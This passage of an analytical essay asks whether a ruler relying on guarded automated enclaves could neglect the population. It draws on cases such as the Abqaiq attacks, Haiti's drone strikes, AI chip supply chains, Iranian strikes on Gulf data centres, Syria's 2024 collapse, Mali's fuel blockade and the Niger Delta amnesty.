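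The imagined ruler would have some advantages over Israel. A mine run by machines has no villages beside it, so in a breach the ruler would lose equipment and some output. Hamas also had money from abroad and about sixteen years in charge of a territory of two million people, during which it built a disciplined armed force. Scattered villagers would find it much harder to build one. But neglect could give an organised group the same opportunity. Mis-Understandings warned that a government that neither makes concessions to protesters nor uses violence against them lets them set up a pseudo-government, which can become dangerous. A ruler who governs by neglect lets people set one up across most of the country.

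Israel's response to the attack bears on the question of killing. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war that followed. Hamas had survived two years of fighting against a well-equipped army with strong foreign backing when a ceasefire began in October 2025.

### The attack on Abqaiq

A guard line can stop attackers on the ground but not things that fly over it. In February 2006 al-Qaeda sent men in cars full of explosives to destroy Abqaiq, the world's largest crude oil processing plant, in eastern Saudi Arabia. Guards stopped them at the gate and the plant kept working, though two guards died.

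On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Abqaiq oil processing plant and the Khurais oil field. Saudi officials counted 25 weapons. The attack stopped about 5.7 million barrels a day of production, roughly half the country's output and 5 per cent of the world's supply. No attackers entered either site, and no deaths were reported. Saudi Arabia spent about $60 billion on its military that year and had air defences near the plant.

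The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, and UN investigators concluded that the Houthis hadn't launched it. The case is therefore much better evidence of what a hostile state could do to an enclave than of what people in a neglected province could do with their own means, at least in 2019.

Since then such weapons have become cheaper and more common. Long-range attack drones of the kind Iran designed cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs around $4 million. One commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thought the 2026 war had shown that Iran could overwhelm its neighbours' air defences with cheap drones. But Ukraine now shoots down many attack drones with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will have the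 advantage in the long run.

Air defence would add few guards in the imagined country but a great deal of cost. A Patriot battery has a crew of about 90 and costs roughly $1 billion with its missiles. Twenty batteries would add only 1,800 people to the 21,000 guards, but they would cost $20 billion, or four years of Angola's oil revenue at early-2000s levels. They would protect the sites but leave most of the corridors exposed. A ruler might reasonably defend three or four sites properly and accept some damage at the others.

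Saudi Arabia supplied customers from its stocks and restored most of the lost output within weeks, because it had spare capacity, engineers and foreign suppliers willing to send parts at once. A ruler with those resources can recover from an occasional successful attack, but a regime with one refinery and no spare parts could lose most of its income for a year.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the most effective fighter of the future would be a young engineer with a small drone or an AI executive with a model that cost billions. If it is the engineer, the hinterland will have plenty of such fighters, though a region that has gone twenty years without schools would have fewer.

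### Drones over Port-au-Prince

Haiti is the closest thing to a test of whether a weak government can use machines to control armed groups on land that it doesn't govern. By early 2025 gangs held about 85 per cent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to UN estimates. That March the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a task force that attacks the gangs with small drones carrying explosives. The task force is supported by Vectus Global, a private military company founded by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater.

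The strikes killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to data that Human Rights Watch compiled from several sources for *Haiti* (2026). The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly didn't belong to any gang. The strikes injured another 738 people. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded near a sports complex where a gang was handing out gifts to children, killing nine children aged 3 to 12. Human Rights Watch said the strikes appeared unlawful and at least some looked like deliberate executions.

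The count of bystanders is probably too low. Many strikes hit crowded neighbourhoods where gang members live among everyone else, and few people can check afterwards who belonged to a gang.

The campaign also grew quickly, with 57 operations between November 2025 and 21 January 2026, compared with 29 in the previous three months. In January police were optimistic that they would soon regain control of the capital, according to hirado.hu's *Széles körű offenzíva indult a bűnbandák ellen Haitin* (2026). They had just attacked one of the homes of Jimmy Chérizier, known as "Barbecue", who leads the main gang coalition.

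Ten months later the gangs still held much of the city and the regions around it, according to Reuters' *Haiti police operation kills 34 suspected gang members in capital* (2026). Early in November the security forces killed Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum, during operations that involved explosive drones, according to Jamaica Observer's *Haitian gang leader killed as security forces intensify operations* (2026). On 19 November police raided the Martissant district and said they had killed at least 34 gang members.

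Martissant is a corridor in the sense used here. The main road from the capital to the south and west runs through it, and thousands of people used to travel it every day. Since gangs began fighting over the district in June 2021, they have charged tolls and shot at cars and buses, and aid workers have used rural back roads to get around it. The November raid was the first significant operation there since the gangs took over, according to Inquisitr's *Haiti police say Martissant raid killed at least 34 suspected gang members* (2026), and it wasn't immediately clear whether police held the area afterwards. The raid took armoured vehicles and officers on the ground as well as drones. Nobody has independently confirmed the police's death toll or their statement that no civilians were hurt.

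More than a year and a half of drone strikes killed well over a thousand people but didn't give the government back the capital or its main road south. This is good evidence that killing from the air doesn't hold ground. Jihadists in Mali have shown how much control of ground can matter to a government by blockading fuel supplies to its capital.

Judged by what a neglectful ruler wants, though, the drones may have done better. Such a ruler would only need the gangs to stay away from the places that matter, and wouldn't want Cité Soleil back. In early 2025 many people feared that the gangs would take the rest of the capital, but the gangs haven't done so. The drones may deserve some of the credit, although Haitian police, foreign officers and residents' own armed groups also fought the gangs, and we can't separate their effects. Haiti's government is poor and its drones are basic, so a richer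 ruler with better machines would presumably achieve more with a similar campaign.

### What fielded machines can do in late 2026

Machines already do a lot of the watching. Cameras and radar can pick out a person or a vehicle and alert an operator. Companies sell drones that take off from a box on a schedule, fly along a pipeline and land to recharge, and one person can supervise several drones. Some air-defence guns have an automatic mode because people would react too slowly to incoming missiles. Once a crew has switched it on, the guns can detect, track and fire at missiles by themselves.

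Machines that shoot at people are less autonomous. South Korean companies have built gun turrets that can find and track a person at long range, and one company originally sold a version that could fire on its own. Its customers asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to approve each shot, the BBC reported in 2015. A manufacturer could presumably remove that step easily, and a ruler who distrusted his own operators might ask for that.

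The war in Ukraine has pushed automation furthest. Many small attack drones can now steer themselves for the last part of a flight after a pilot has picked the target, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but some have weapons. In late 2025 a Ukrainian unit said a robot with a machine gun had held a position at the front for 45 days. People controlled it remotely and serviced it about every two days.

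Drones in Ukraine still work alongside a very large number of people. Ukraine made several million drones in 2025 and had around 900,000 people in its armed forces, for a front of roughly 1,200 km. A small attack drone usually has a crew of two to four. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that foot soldiers are as important as ever and that the war has mainly reduced the value of expensive armour. But Ukraine is fighting one of the world's largest armies, so its numbers are an upper limit for a ruler facing bandits or villagers.

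No government has publicly shown that it can protect a large site from armed attack without people close by. A rough guess at the staff for the imagined country might look like this, with every rate invented:

- **Operators:** one person on duty watches 5 km of line, which takes about 2,100 staff over all shifts.
- **Technicians:** one for each kilometre to repair and recharge the machines, which is another 2,100.
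- **Response teams:** 150 people at each of the twenty sites, or 3,000.
- **Air defence:** 1,800 for the twenty batteries.

The total is about 9,000 people, less than half of the 23,000 the ruler would need with human guards and the same air defences. Letting software decide when to fire would remove most of the operators, but they are less than a quarter of the 9,000. Automating repair would reduce the force more, but the rest of the staff would stay until robots could both repair other robots in the field and deal with an armed group that had got inside the fence, and current robots can't do either reliably.

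The decision to shoot matters more for obedience, because the operators could refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who replaced them with software would remove that check but would still depend on the technicians. Even unarmed, 2,000 people who know how to keep the machines running, and therefore how to stop them, could threaten the ruler about as much as an army officer could. A ruler could split the technicians into rival groups, as Taylor did with his security units, and give different sites separate networks and suppliers. That would require more staff and spare parts, and would make it harder for the sites to help each other in an attack.

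## Whether an automated economy fits inside enclaves

An oil enclave can be small because the rest of the world makes almost everything it needs. Angola, for example, did not have to make its own drill bits. A ruler who lived off data centres and robots would need much more complicated equipment. He would also have to replace it more often, because companies usually replace AI chips after about five years, while an oil platform can last for decades.

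### Where an AI chip comes from

An AI chip designed by an American company such as Nvidia begins as quartz. Furnaces, most of them in China, turn quartz into silicon. After purifying the silicon, manufacturers melt it in a crucible, pull out a single large crystal and slice it into wafers. The crucible must also be extremely pure, and most of the quartz for crucibles comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. A hurricane shut those mines for a couple of weeks in 2024. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers.

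Lithography machines then print circuits onto the wafer with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. A laser in each machine hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off the ultraviolet light. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors that focus the light come from Zeiss, both German companies. A standard machine costs around $200 million. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded.

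The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel. Processing each wafer takes months and hundreds of steps. TSMC coats it with light-sensitive chemicals, mainly from Japan, and cools it with helium. About a third of the world's helium comes from Qatar, which ships it through the Strait of Hormuz.

The finished chip needs very fast memory beside it. Three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC usually joins the memory and the processor in one package. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, supplies almost all of the film that insulates the board under the package. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packages into servers.

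No country can make all of this today. The factories take up little land, so in principle a ruler could fence them off. But ASML has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers, and TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. These companies depend on universities and on cities where engineers want to live, so the chip industry has more in common with the Zambian Copperbelt than with Angola's oil.

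But a ruler might not need the newest chips. Cameras, patrol drones and mining trucks can use older chips, which many more factories make. China, which can't buy EUV machines, has made fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, though at a higher cost. The motors in drones and robots are another weak point, because the strongest magnets contain rare earths, and China refines about 90 per cent of those.

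### Powering a data centre

A data centre that uses one gigawatt (GW) of electricity can run roughly half a million of the newest AI chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one that size, called Stargate UAE, as the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus near Abu Dhabi. At full load the first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the full campus would use a quarter as much as the whole country does, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

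State companies are building two kinds of power plant to keep up. One combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 GW day and night, and costs $6.1 billion. The other is a 1 GW gas plant that will supply data centres and costs $980 million.

The choice between solar and gas changes what a ruler has to guard. At about two hectares per megawatt, typical of solar farms, the panels would cover about 100 square kilometres, four times the area of the planned campus. A gas plant takes up very little space, but without stored fuel it stops if someone cuts the pipeline. In the imagined country, where most guards already protect corridors, a ruler might pay extra for solar panels next to the data centre.

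### Drones against data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE with drones, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

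Amazon's UAE data centres form three zones, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones took out two zones, disrupting several large banks and a ride-hailing app. In some places, the fire suppression systems also caused water damage.

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said in September it couldn't recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, restored most of its oil output within weeks of the Abqaiq attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Amazon had less need to hurry. It could send customers to data centres in other countries, which a ruler with a single campus couldn't do.

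Another Amazon site in Bahrain suffered damage in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July, Iran claimed that its cruise missiles had hit Amazon's main hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

"Data centers are soft targets," Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM. They are big and anyone can find them on Google Maps. Owners can install jammers and nets fairly cheaply, or pay much more for missile defences or an underground building. Six people familiar with the 5 GW campus told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new plan, which isn't final, would spread the campus over many smaller sites.

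Spreading data centers across more sites makes it harder to disable them all in one attack, but it costs more. Each site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and large AI training runs work best when the chips are close together. A neglectful ruler would also have more fences and corridors to guard, which would make the sites easier for people on the ground to attack.

As at Abqaiq, the attacker was a state with long-range weapons, so the strikes are weak evidence about what villagers could do to a data centre.

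### One enclave state in a trading world

A single enclave state that can trade with a functioning world has the easiest task. It can buy chips, robots and power equipment, as Equatorial Guinea bought gas plants. It doesn't need to make anything complicated, but it needs something to sell, an open port, and foreign governments that allow the trade.

The last condition is serious. In July 2026 the United States gave the Emirati company G42, and American companies working in the UAE, access to advanced chips without export licences, EnterpriseAM reports. Washington could withdraw that access. A ruler who relies on such chips depends on the United States in a way that Angola's government never depended on any one seller of drill pipes.

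The equipment is also expensive to replace. Stargate UAE's first phase will cost about $30 billion. If two-thirds of that pays for servers that last five years, replacing them costs $4 billion a year. A ruler could keep old servers running longer, but customers would probably go elsewhere for faster ones.

Customers for computing can leave much more quickly than customers for copper, because a computing job can run in any country with spare chips, while copper buyers have only so many mines to choose from. Haranas quotes Amazon as saying that most of its Gulf customers had been able to resume operations in other regions. Investors haven't fled the Gulf, though. Construction continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects there, and in September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. A rich enclave can probably survive an occasional attack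 if its suppliers are patient.

The Gulf monarchies show that a state can buy its way into the AI economy without making chips, though they don't neglect their citizens.

### A bloc of enclave states

Suppose instead that many countries neglect their hinterlands and trade mostly with one another. To make the newest chips, this bloc would need the factories of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, or substitutes for them. Most of these countries are democracies with highly educated workforces. Until machines can replace the engineers, a government that neglected its people would damage the industry the bloc needed.

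A bloc built around China is easier to imagine, because China already makes robots, batteries, solar panels and older chips in huge numbers. Its members would have to accept slower or more expensive computing, which might not matter if their main enemies were poorly armed villagers, but would if they were competing with a rival bloc that had better chips.

Each member would strongly want the others' sites to be well guarded. If rebels closed the only plant that made a key chemical, every chip factory in the bloc could stop within months. Members might send troops to protect one another's sites, as Morocco, France and Belgium did for Mobutu. They would also need shipping lanes that none of them could guard alone. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed some data-centre construction in the Gulf, according to a consultancy that EnterpriseAM cites.

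The bloc is at a disadvantage because a lone enclave state can rely on other countries to educate engineers and invent machines. If every supplier abandoned its people at once, data centres and robots would have to do that work.

### A ruler with no outside economy

A ruler with nobody to trade with would have to make everything, including the machines that make machines. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how that could become possible. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

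They expect AI to transform physical work in stages. First, AI would direct human workers through phones and sensors. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold, since workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times better run, and former office workers would double the number of manual workers. Next, robots would become good enough to do all physical work, including building robots and factories. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves even faster, perhaps doubling in days, as fruit flies do.

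The period when AI directs human labour is a problem for the idea that rulers would neglect their people, because rulers would then have more reason than before to want healthy workers. People would lose their economic value only once robots could replace them.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly robots could double in number once they can copy themselves:

- American manufacturing produces about half as much value each year as its physical capital is worth, so factories that only made more factories could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
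- A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night at twice the average pace would be worth six times as much, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and cost of building new factories pushes the estimate up to one or two years, and cheap AI labour might bring it back down to about one.

The second method depends on a robot that nobody has built. The note gives the initial doubling time as around a year in one passage and a few years in another.

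Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result from better data, US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. Assuming that machines do all the work and that nobody invents anything else, Binder found that output could double roughly every year. It would double every 20 months if half of it went to people instead of new factories. He concludes that an automated sector wouldn't need any supplies from the rest of the economy.

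If Binder is right, a ruler could eventually do without the outside world. But his tables describe the whole American economy, and the method assumes that every industry can run at any size, with half the inputs giving half the output, which isn't true of chip factories.

A campus with 500,000 chips that replaces a fifth of them each year needs 100,000 new chips a year. About 60 large chips fit on a wafer, so even if half are faulty, the ruler needs only about 3,300 wafers a year. A large chip factory costs about $20 billion to build and can process that many wafers in about a week. The ruler would also need factories to make lithography machines, though it might need only one new machine every few years. An isolated enclave economy would therefore be extremely wasteful unless it was very large or somebody invented a way to make good chips on a small scale.

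In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical account of the same kind of model, one reader thought that the difficulty of doubling advanced chip production might be the main limit on growth. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector and that the model didn't test for one. Another reader suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up.

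An isolated ruler could also keep the guards running for a time without an industrial explosion by stockpiling chips, motors and spare parts. The stockpile might last a decade or two if nobody outside was improving their weapons.

### Whether the enclaves would spread

An economy that keeps doubling needs more ore, energy and land. In the imagined country, the guarded land covers 0.4 per cent of the territory. If output doubled every year and the guarded land grew in step with it, that land would cover the whole country in eight years. If the land doubled only once for every three doublings of output, it would take 24 years.

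Davidson and Hadshar think that energy, not raw materials, will be the final limit. Five per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body, compared with fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth before, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. They still call resource limits an important area for further research, and warn that if one type of equipment stays expensive, it could slow everything else.

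Mining might not take much more land for a while. It is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's calculation, so even much more expensive ore would barely slow growth. Copper might be an early problem. Miners dug ore with about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5 per cent. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, an economy ten times the present size would lower that to about 0.15 per cent, so miners would have to dig up and crush far more rock for each tonne of metal. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil would run short sooner, which would push the economy towards nuclear power or solar panels, and solar panels need a lot of land.

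A ruler who wants palaces and a quiet life could choose to stop expanding at twenty sites, but a ruler with rivals may not be able to. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production. That could produce a much larger arsenal, so stopping would be dangerous unless everyone stopped.

A small, fixed set of enclaves therefore fits best with a ruler who trades with the rest of the world and faces no serious military competitor. A ruler in an arms race would be more likely to want the hinterland's land, and would then clear people off it instead of neglecting them. One commenter under *The AI industrial explosion part 1* compared the owners of automated factories to visitors on an alien planet, where the inhabitants matter only if they live on land with something useful. The visitors could then pay them for it, trick them, push them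 out or kill them.

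## How long such arrangements last

A ruler who is content with a few sites still has to hold them year after year. Mobutu did so for more than three decades, and Charles Taylor for six years after his election. More recently, the governments of Syria and Mali kept a core of territory while armed groups took much of the rest. Syria's government fell in 2024, and Mali's was still in power in October 2026 but needed huge armed convoys to get fuel to its capital.

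### Useful Syria

In the first years of the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad kept soldiers all over the country. Kozak (2015), an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, called this an "Army in All Corners" strategy. Remote garrisons kept up the appearance of a national government and supported Assad's claim that the only alternative to him was a failed state run by jihadists.

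Assad didn't have enough troops for this. In March 2015 the army lost the provincial capital of Idlib, and over the next two months it lost the last border crossing into Jordan and the desert city of Palmyra, as Carnegie Endowment's *Falling Back, Fighting On* (2015) recounts. After taking Palmyra, Islamic State began to seize or destroy parts of the country's energy infrastructure.

On 26 July 2015 Assad admitted on television that the army was short of men. Reuters' *Syria's Assad* quotes him saying that it was sometimes "forced to give up areas" in order to hold more important ones. He hinted that these might include politically symbolic cities and regions with key infrastructure. The day before, his government had announced an amnesty for deserters and draft dodgers, according to DW's *Assad admits troop shortages* (2015). He hoped it would bring back a few thousand men.

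People called the densely populated west that Assad kept, including Damascus, "useful Syria". Russia's air force joined the war in September 2015, but Mneimneh (2015), in *Will Assad Create a "Useful Syria"?*, doubted that even this smaller Syria could be secure, because the regime was so weak. With Russian and Iranian help, Assad retook all of Aleppo in 2016 and the south in 2018. In 2020 Russia and Turkey agreed to freeze the front lines.

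Lister (2020) reported in *Syria Still Matters* that Assad held a little over 60 per cent of Syria's territory that September. Almost 8 million people, about 45 per cent of those still in the country, lived outside his authority. A Kurdish-led force with American support held most of the oil and much of the farmland.

Syria was nearly the opposite of the imagined country with its twenty sites. Assad kept the cities, which needed bread, fuel and salaries, and lost most of the oil wells. He retreated under attack, not by choice, and took land back whenever his allies made that possible. So Syria mainly tests whether a regime can survive while its enemies govern the places it has left. Assad's regime survived for more than nine years after his speech.

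### Eleven days in 2024

On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that controlled most of Idlib, advanced on Aleppo. They took the city in two days. Hama fell on 5 December, and by 8 December the rebels had reached Damascus and Assad had fled to Moscow.

Soldiers' pay and conditions explain part of the collapse. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024) describes Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript at an outpost near Idlib. The outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, because some of the others had bribed their officers to let them go, and his superiors didn't trust one of the three with a gun. Khouli earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, since thieves often took the rations. When his commander phoned to say that a rebel convoy was coming, he put his phone on airplane mode, changed into civilian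 clothes and walked away, and everyone else followed.

Other units were in a similar state. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a platoon that had eight soldiers instead of 30. Some officers sent men home and kept their salaries.

The best-equipped loyal units left Damascus undefended, and low pay doesn't explain why. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) thinks Assad had abandoned nearly every group that supported him. Farmers lost state credit, and businesses faced repeated shakedowns. The Alawites, the Assads' own religious minority and a major source of army recruits, had lost tens of thousands of men defending him while their living standards kept falling. Assad had in effect neglected people inside useful Syria as well as outside it.

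Sayigh suspects that the army's commanders finally gave up when they realised that Assad could no longer get foreign help. He compares Syria with Egypt, Libya, Algeria and Sudan, where armies also abandoned presidents who had lost foreign support or seemed about to lose it.

Foreigners had been holding the Syrian army together. Iranian advisers and allied militias ran much of its command structure, but many of the Iranians left after an air strike killed several of their senior commanders in Damascus in April 2024. Most fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports, had gone home by October to fight Israel. Russia had about 7,500 personnel in Syria that year, few of them ground troops, according to SWP, a German foreign policy institute.

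Giustozzi's *Russia and the Collapse of the Assad Regime* drew on 30 interviews, mostly with Syrian officers and officials. He concluded that Russia had cut its funding heavily from late 2023, partly because of a Syrian crackdown on officers close to Moscow. He couldn't establish whether Russia was deliberately putting pressure on Assad or the relationship had simply gone wrong.

The rebels had also prepared well, spending years bringing their groups under a single operations room. New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo* (2024) reports that they placed sleeper cells in the city, infiltrated a high-level security meeting at which an Iranian general and several Syrian officers died, and bypassed the strongest army positions. They met no Syrian troops inside Aleppo, only police and security men, who left immediately. SWP thinks the offensive needed Turkey's approval, and that Turkey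 expected a limited operation. The extent of their success surprised the rebels too, so their planning explains the fall of Aleppo better than the fall of Damascus.

HTS held territory in Idlib, where it ran a government that provided schools, housing and utilities, according to RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore. Assad also faced a threat from the south, where Russia had insisted that 20,000 to 25,000 former rebels keep their weapons under the 2018 peace deals. They turned on him in December 2024 and took the south within days.

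These explanations are compatible, and most of the witnesses have an interest in one of them. A deserter has reason to talk about bad pay, and Iranian commanders have reason to blame Syrian soldiers for not fighting. The timing suggests the loss of foreign support was decisive. Soldiers had been poor and the rebels organising for years, but the Iranian and Hezbollah withdrawals and the Russian cuts all came in the last year or so. In 2015 the army was also short of men and losing ground, but Russia stepped in.

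Although Assad's commanders didn't defend him, they didn't stage a coup, the fate that the rulers Reno describes feared most. Sayigh notes that the Syrian army was too entangled with Assad's personal networks to act independently the way Egypt's army did when it pushed out President Mubarak in 2011.

### Mali's fuel convoys

Mali has no coast and imports 95 per cent of its fuel by road. On 3 September 2025 JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, declared a blockade on fuel coming from Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Its fighters destroyed at least 130 tankers in the first few months, according to an investigation cited in allAfrica's *900 Tankers Under Escort* (2026). In Bamako, the capital, drivers queued for hours, schools closed, and the government rationed fuel.

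The army began escorting tankers, and from November 2025 about 200 to 300 a week got through, according to an Institute for Security Studies analysis republished by Premium Times. Other trade also suffered, with more than 2,000 containers bound for Mali stuck in the port of Dakar by late November. In February 2026 around 4,000 empty containers were stuck in Bamako because drivers were afraid to take them back.

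The blockade eased early in 2026, but on 25 April JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist movement, attacked Bamako, the garrison town of Kati and three other towns. They killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. The government also lost Kidal, a northern town that its soldiers and Russian mercenaries had recaptured in 2023. On 30 April, JNIM blockaded the capital's western routes, and it began attacking convoys on the road from Guinea, a route that had been fairly safe. The authorities arrested suspects, including serving soldiers. Le Monde reported a temporary truce in exchange for 100 detainees, but the army denied negotiating.

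On 14 September 2026 the government announced that more than 900 tankers had reached Bamako under escort. At the earlier rate, that many would have taken at least three weeks to arrive. The size of the convoy is a sign of how dangerous the road had become for trucks travelling alone.

The escorts include Africa Corps, a Russian state force that replaced the Wagner mercenary group and has perhaps a thousand people in Mali. Mali reportedly pays it with mining concessions and gold-refining deals. Mali also uses Turkish drones. An analysis quoted by allAfrica describes a stalemate, in which JNIM is too weak to cut Bamako off completely and the government's forces are too thin to reopen the roads. The Institute for Security Studies had warned in October 2025 that the army could escort convoys on only a few roads at a time, and only for a limited period. It thought the army would have to push the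 fighters away from the roads.

Mali's government probably didn't choose to neglect its countryside, where jihadists now run many villages. It can't govern there. But a ruler who had left on purpose would face the same difficulty. Gold is Mali's main export, and the mines can be profitable while the capital runs short of diesel. A government that pays for its escorts with mining rights also gives up part of its future income to keep one road open.

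### Angola and Equatorial Guinea

Two of the longest-lasting governments in Africa have depended on offshore oil. José Eduardo dos Santos was president of Angola from 1979 to 2017, and his party has ruled since 1975. President Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea for 46 years by August 2025.

Angola's government outlasted UNITA, a large and well-organised enemy with foreign support and its own income from diamonds. UNITA couldn't reach the offshore oil fields. *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation* (Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei, 2022) describes how new deep-water technology allowed Angola to double its offshore production at the end of the 1990s, while oil prices were rising fast. The government borrowed against future oil revenue, bought weapons and attacked in 1999. It destroyed UNITA as a conventional army, and the war ended in 2002 after soldiers killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi.

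Obiang had no comparable enemy inside the country. The serious attempts to remove him came from abroad. In 2004 Zimbabwe arrested a planeload of mercenaries who had stopped in Harare to collect weapons for a coup against him. In 2009 gunmen in speedboats attacked the presidential palace in Malabo, which is on an island, and his guards drove them off.

### Oil on land and oil at sea

The difference between Angola's oil and UNITA's diamonds is part of a wider pattern. Andersen and colleagues studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 to test whether a rise in the world oil price made conflict more likely to escalate, either from peace to conflict or from conflict to war. They used the world price because most countries can't control it, and weighted its changes by how much onshore and offshore oil each country produced relative to the size of its economy.

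Across all the countries together, a rise in the oil price had no significant effect, apparently because onshore and offshore oil have opposite effects. For a big onshore producer like Iraq, a rise of one standard deviation in the price raised the probability of escalation by 3 percentage points, or 28 per cent of its average. For Azerbaijan, whose oil is mostly offshore, the same rise lowered the probability by 1.6 points, or 39 per cent of its average. A price rise tends to make conflict more likely when more than about 38 per cent of a country's oil comes from land.

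They explain this with a model of a fight between a government and a rebel group. Both gain from a higher oil price, but the rebels can steal only oil on land. If *n* is the share of oil produced onshore and *d* is the share of that oil which the rebels manage to steal, a price rise strengthens the government relative to the rebels when

*n* < 1 / (*d* × (1 + *g*))

Here *g* measures how much more an extra dollar adds, proportionally, to the rebels' fighting capacity than to the government's. It might be large, since a thousand dollars can add a lot to the strength of a group with two hundred rifles. Suppose the rebels steal a tenth of the onshore oil and *g* is 19. Then the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 20), or one-half, so the government gains on the rebels if less than half of its oil is on land.

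Conflict can rise even below that threshold, because a higher price also makes the government more valuable to capture, and rebels may fight harder for it even if they have become relatively weaker.

Data on rebel strength support the explanation. When the oil price rose, rebels became stronger relative to the government in countries with mostly onshore oil, and weaker in countries with mostly offshore oil. The study is about fighting, though, and a government can survive a great deal of fighting. Offshore oil isn't completely safe either. In June 2008 Nigerian militants in speedboats attacked Bonga, a Shell oil platform about 120 kilometres out to sea, and shut down around a tenth of the country's production.

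### Buying quiet in the Niger Delta

Andersen and colleagues note that Nigeria has frequent conflict even though only a limited share of its oil is onshore, and they attribute this to a state too weak to secure its onshore facilities. The wells and pipelines of the Niger Delta run through creeks, swamps and villages where millions of people live, and oil spills have damaged their farms and fishing grounds. The region isn't strictly a case of neglect, because its states elect governors and get an extra share of oil revenue, but many residents have benefited little from either.

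From early 2006 the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta (MEND) and other armed groups bombed pipelines and kidnapped oil workers. The government sent a military task force, but the attacks continued. By mid-2009 Nigeria was producing well under 2 million barrels of oil a day, down from about 2.5 million before the attacks. That May the army launched a large offensive in the western delta that destroyed villages and drove thousands of people from their homes.

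In June 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua offered an amnesty. Militants who handed in their weapons would get training and 65,000 naira a month, a little over $400 at the time. About 20,000 people signed up by the October deadline, and later rounds took the total to 30,000. Attacks fell sharply, and oil production recovered to well over 2 million barrels a day in 2010.

The stipends for 30,000 people cost roughly $150 million a year. If peace added half a million barrels a day at $75 each, the extra oil was worth almost $14 billion a year, and the stipends came to about 1 per cent of that. Not all of the oil money went to the government, but the stipends were still a very cheap way to protect pipelines. The May offensive may also have helped by persuading some commanders to accept the offer.

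The payments had to continue, however. In 2016 a new government under President Muhammadu Buhari planned to cut the programme's budget by about 70 per cent, while prosecutors pursued a former MEND commander known as Tompolo. A new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, blew up pipelines, and oil production fell to about 1.4 million barrels a day. The government restored the money. In 2022 it hired a company linked to Tompolo to guard pipelines, reportedly for 48 billion naira (over $100 million) a year.

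The delta became calmer because the government paid the people who could attack it. Most residents never carried a gun and got nothing from the programme. Paying potential attackers also encourages others to form armed groups, which is a disadvantage for a ruler who wants to ignore the hinterland.

### What a captured mine pays for

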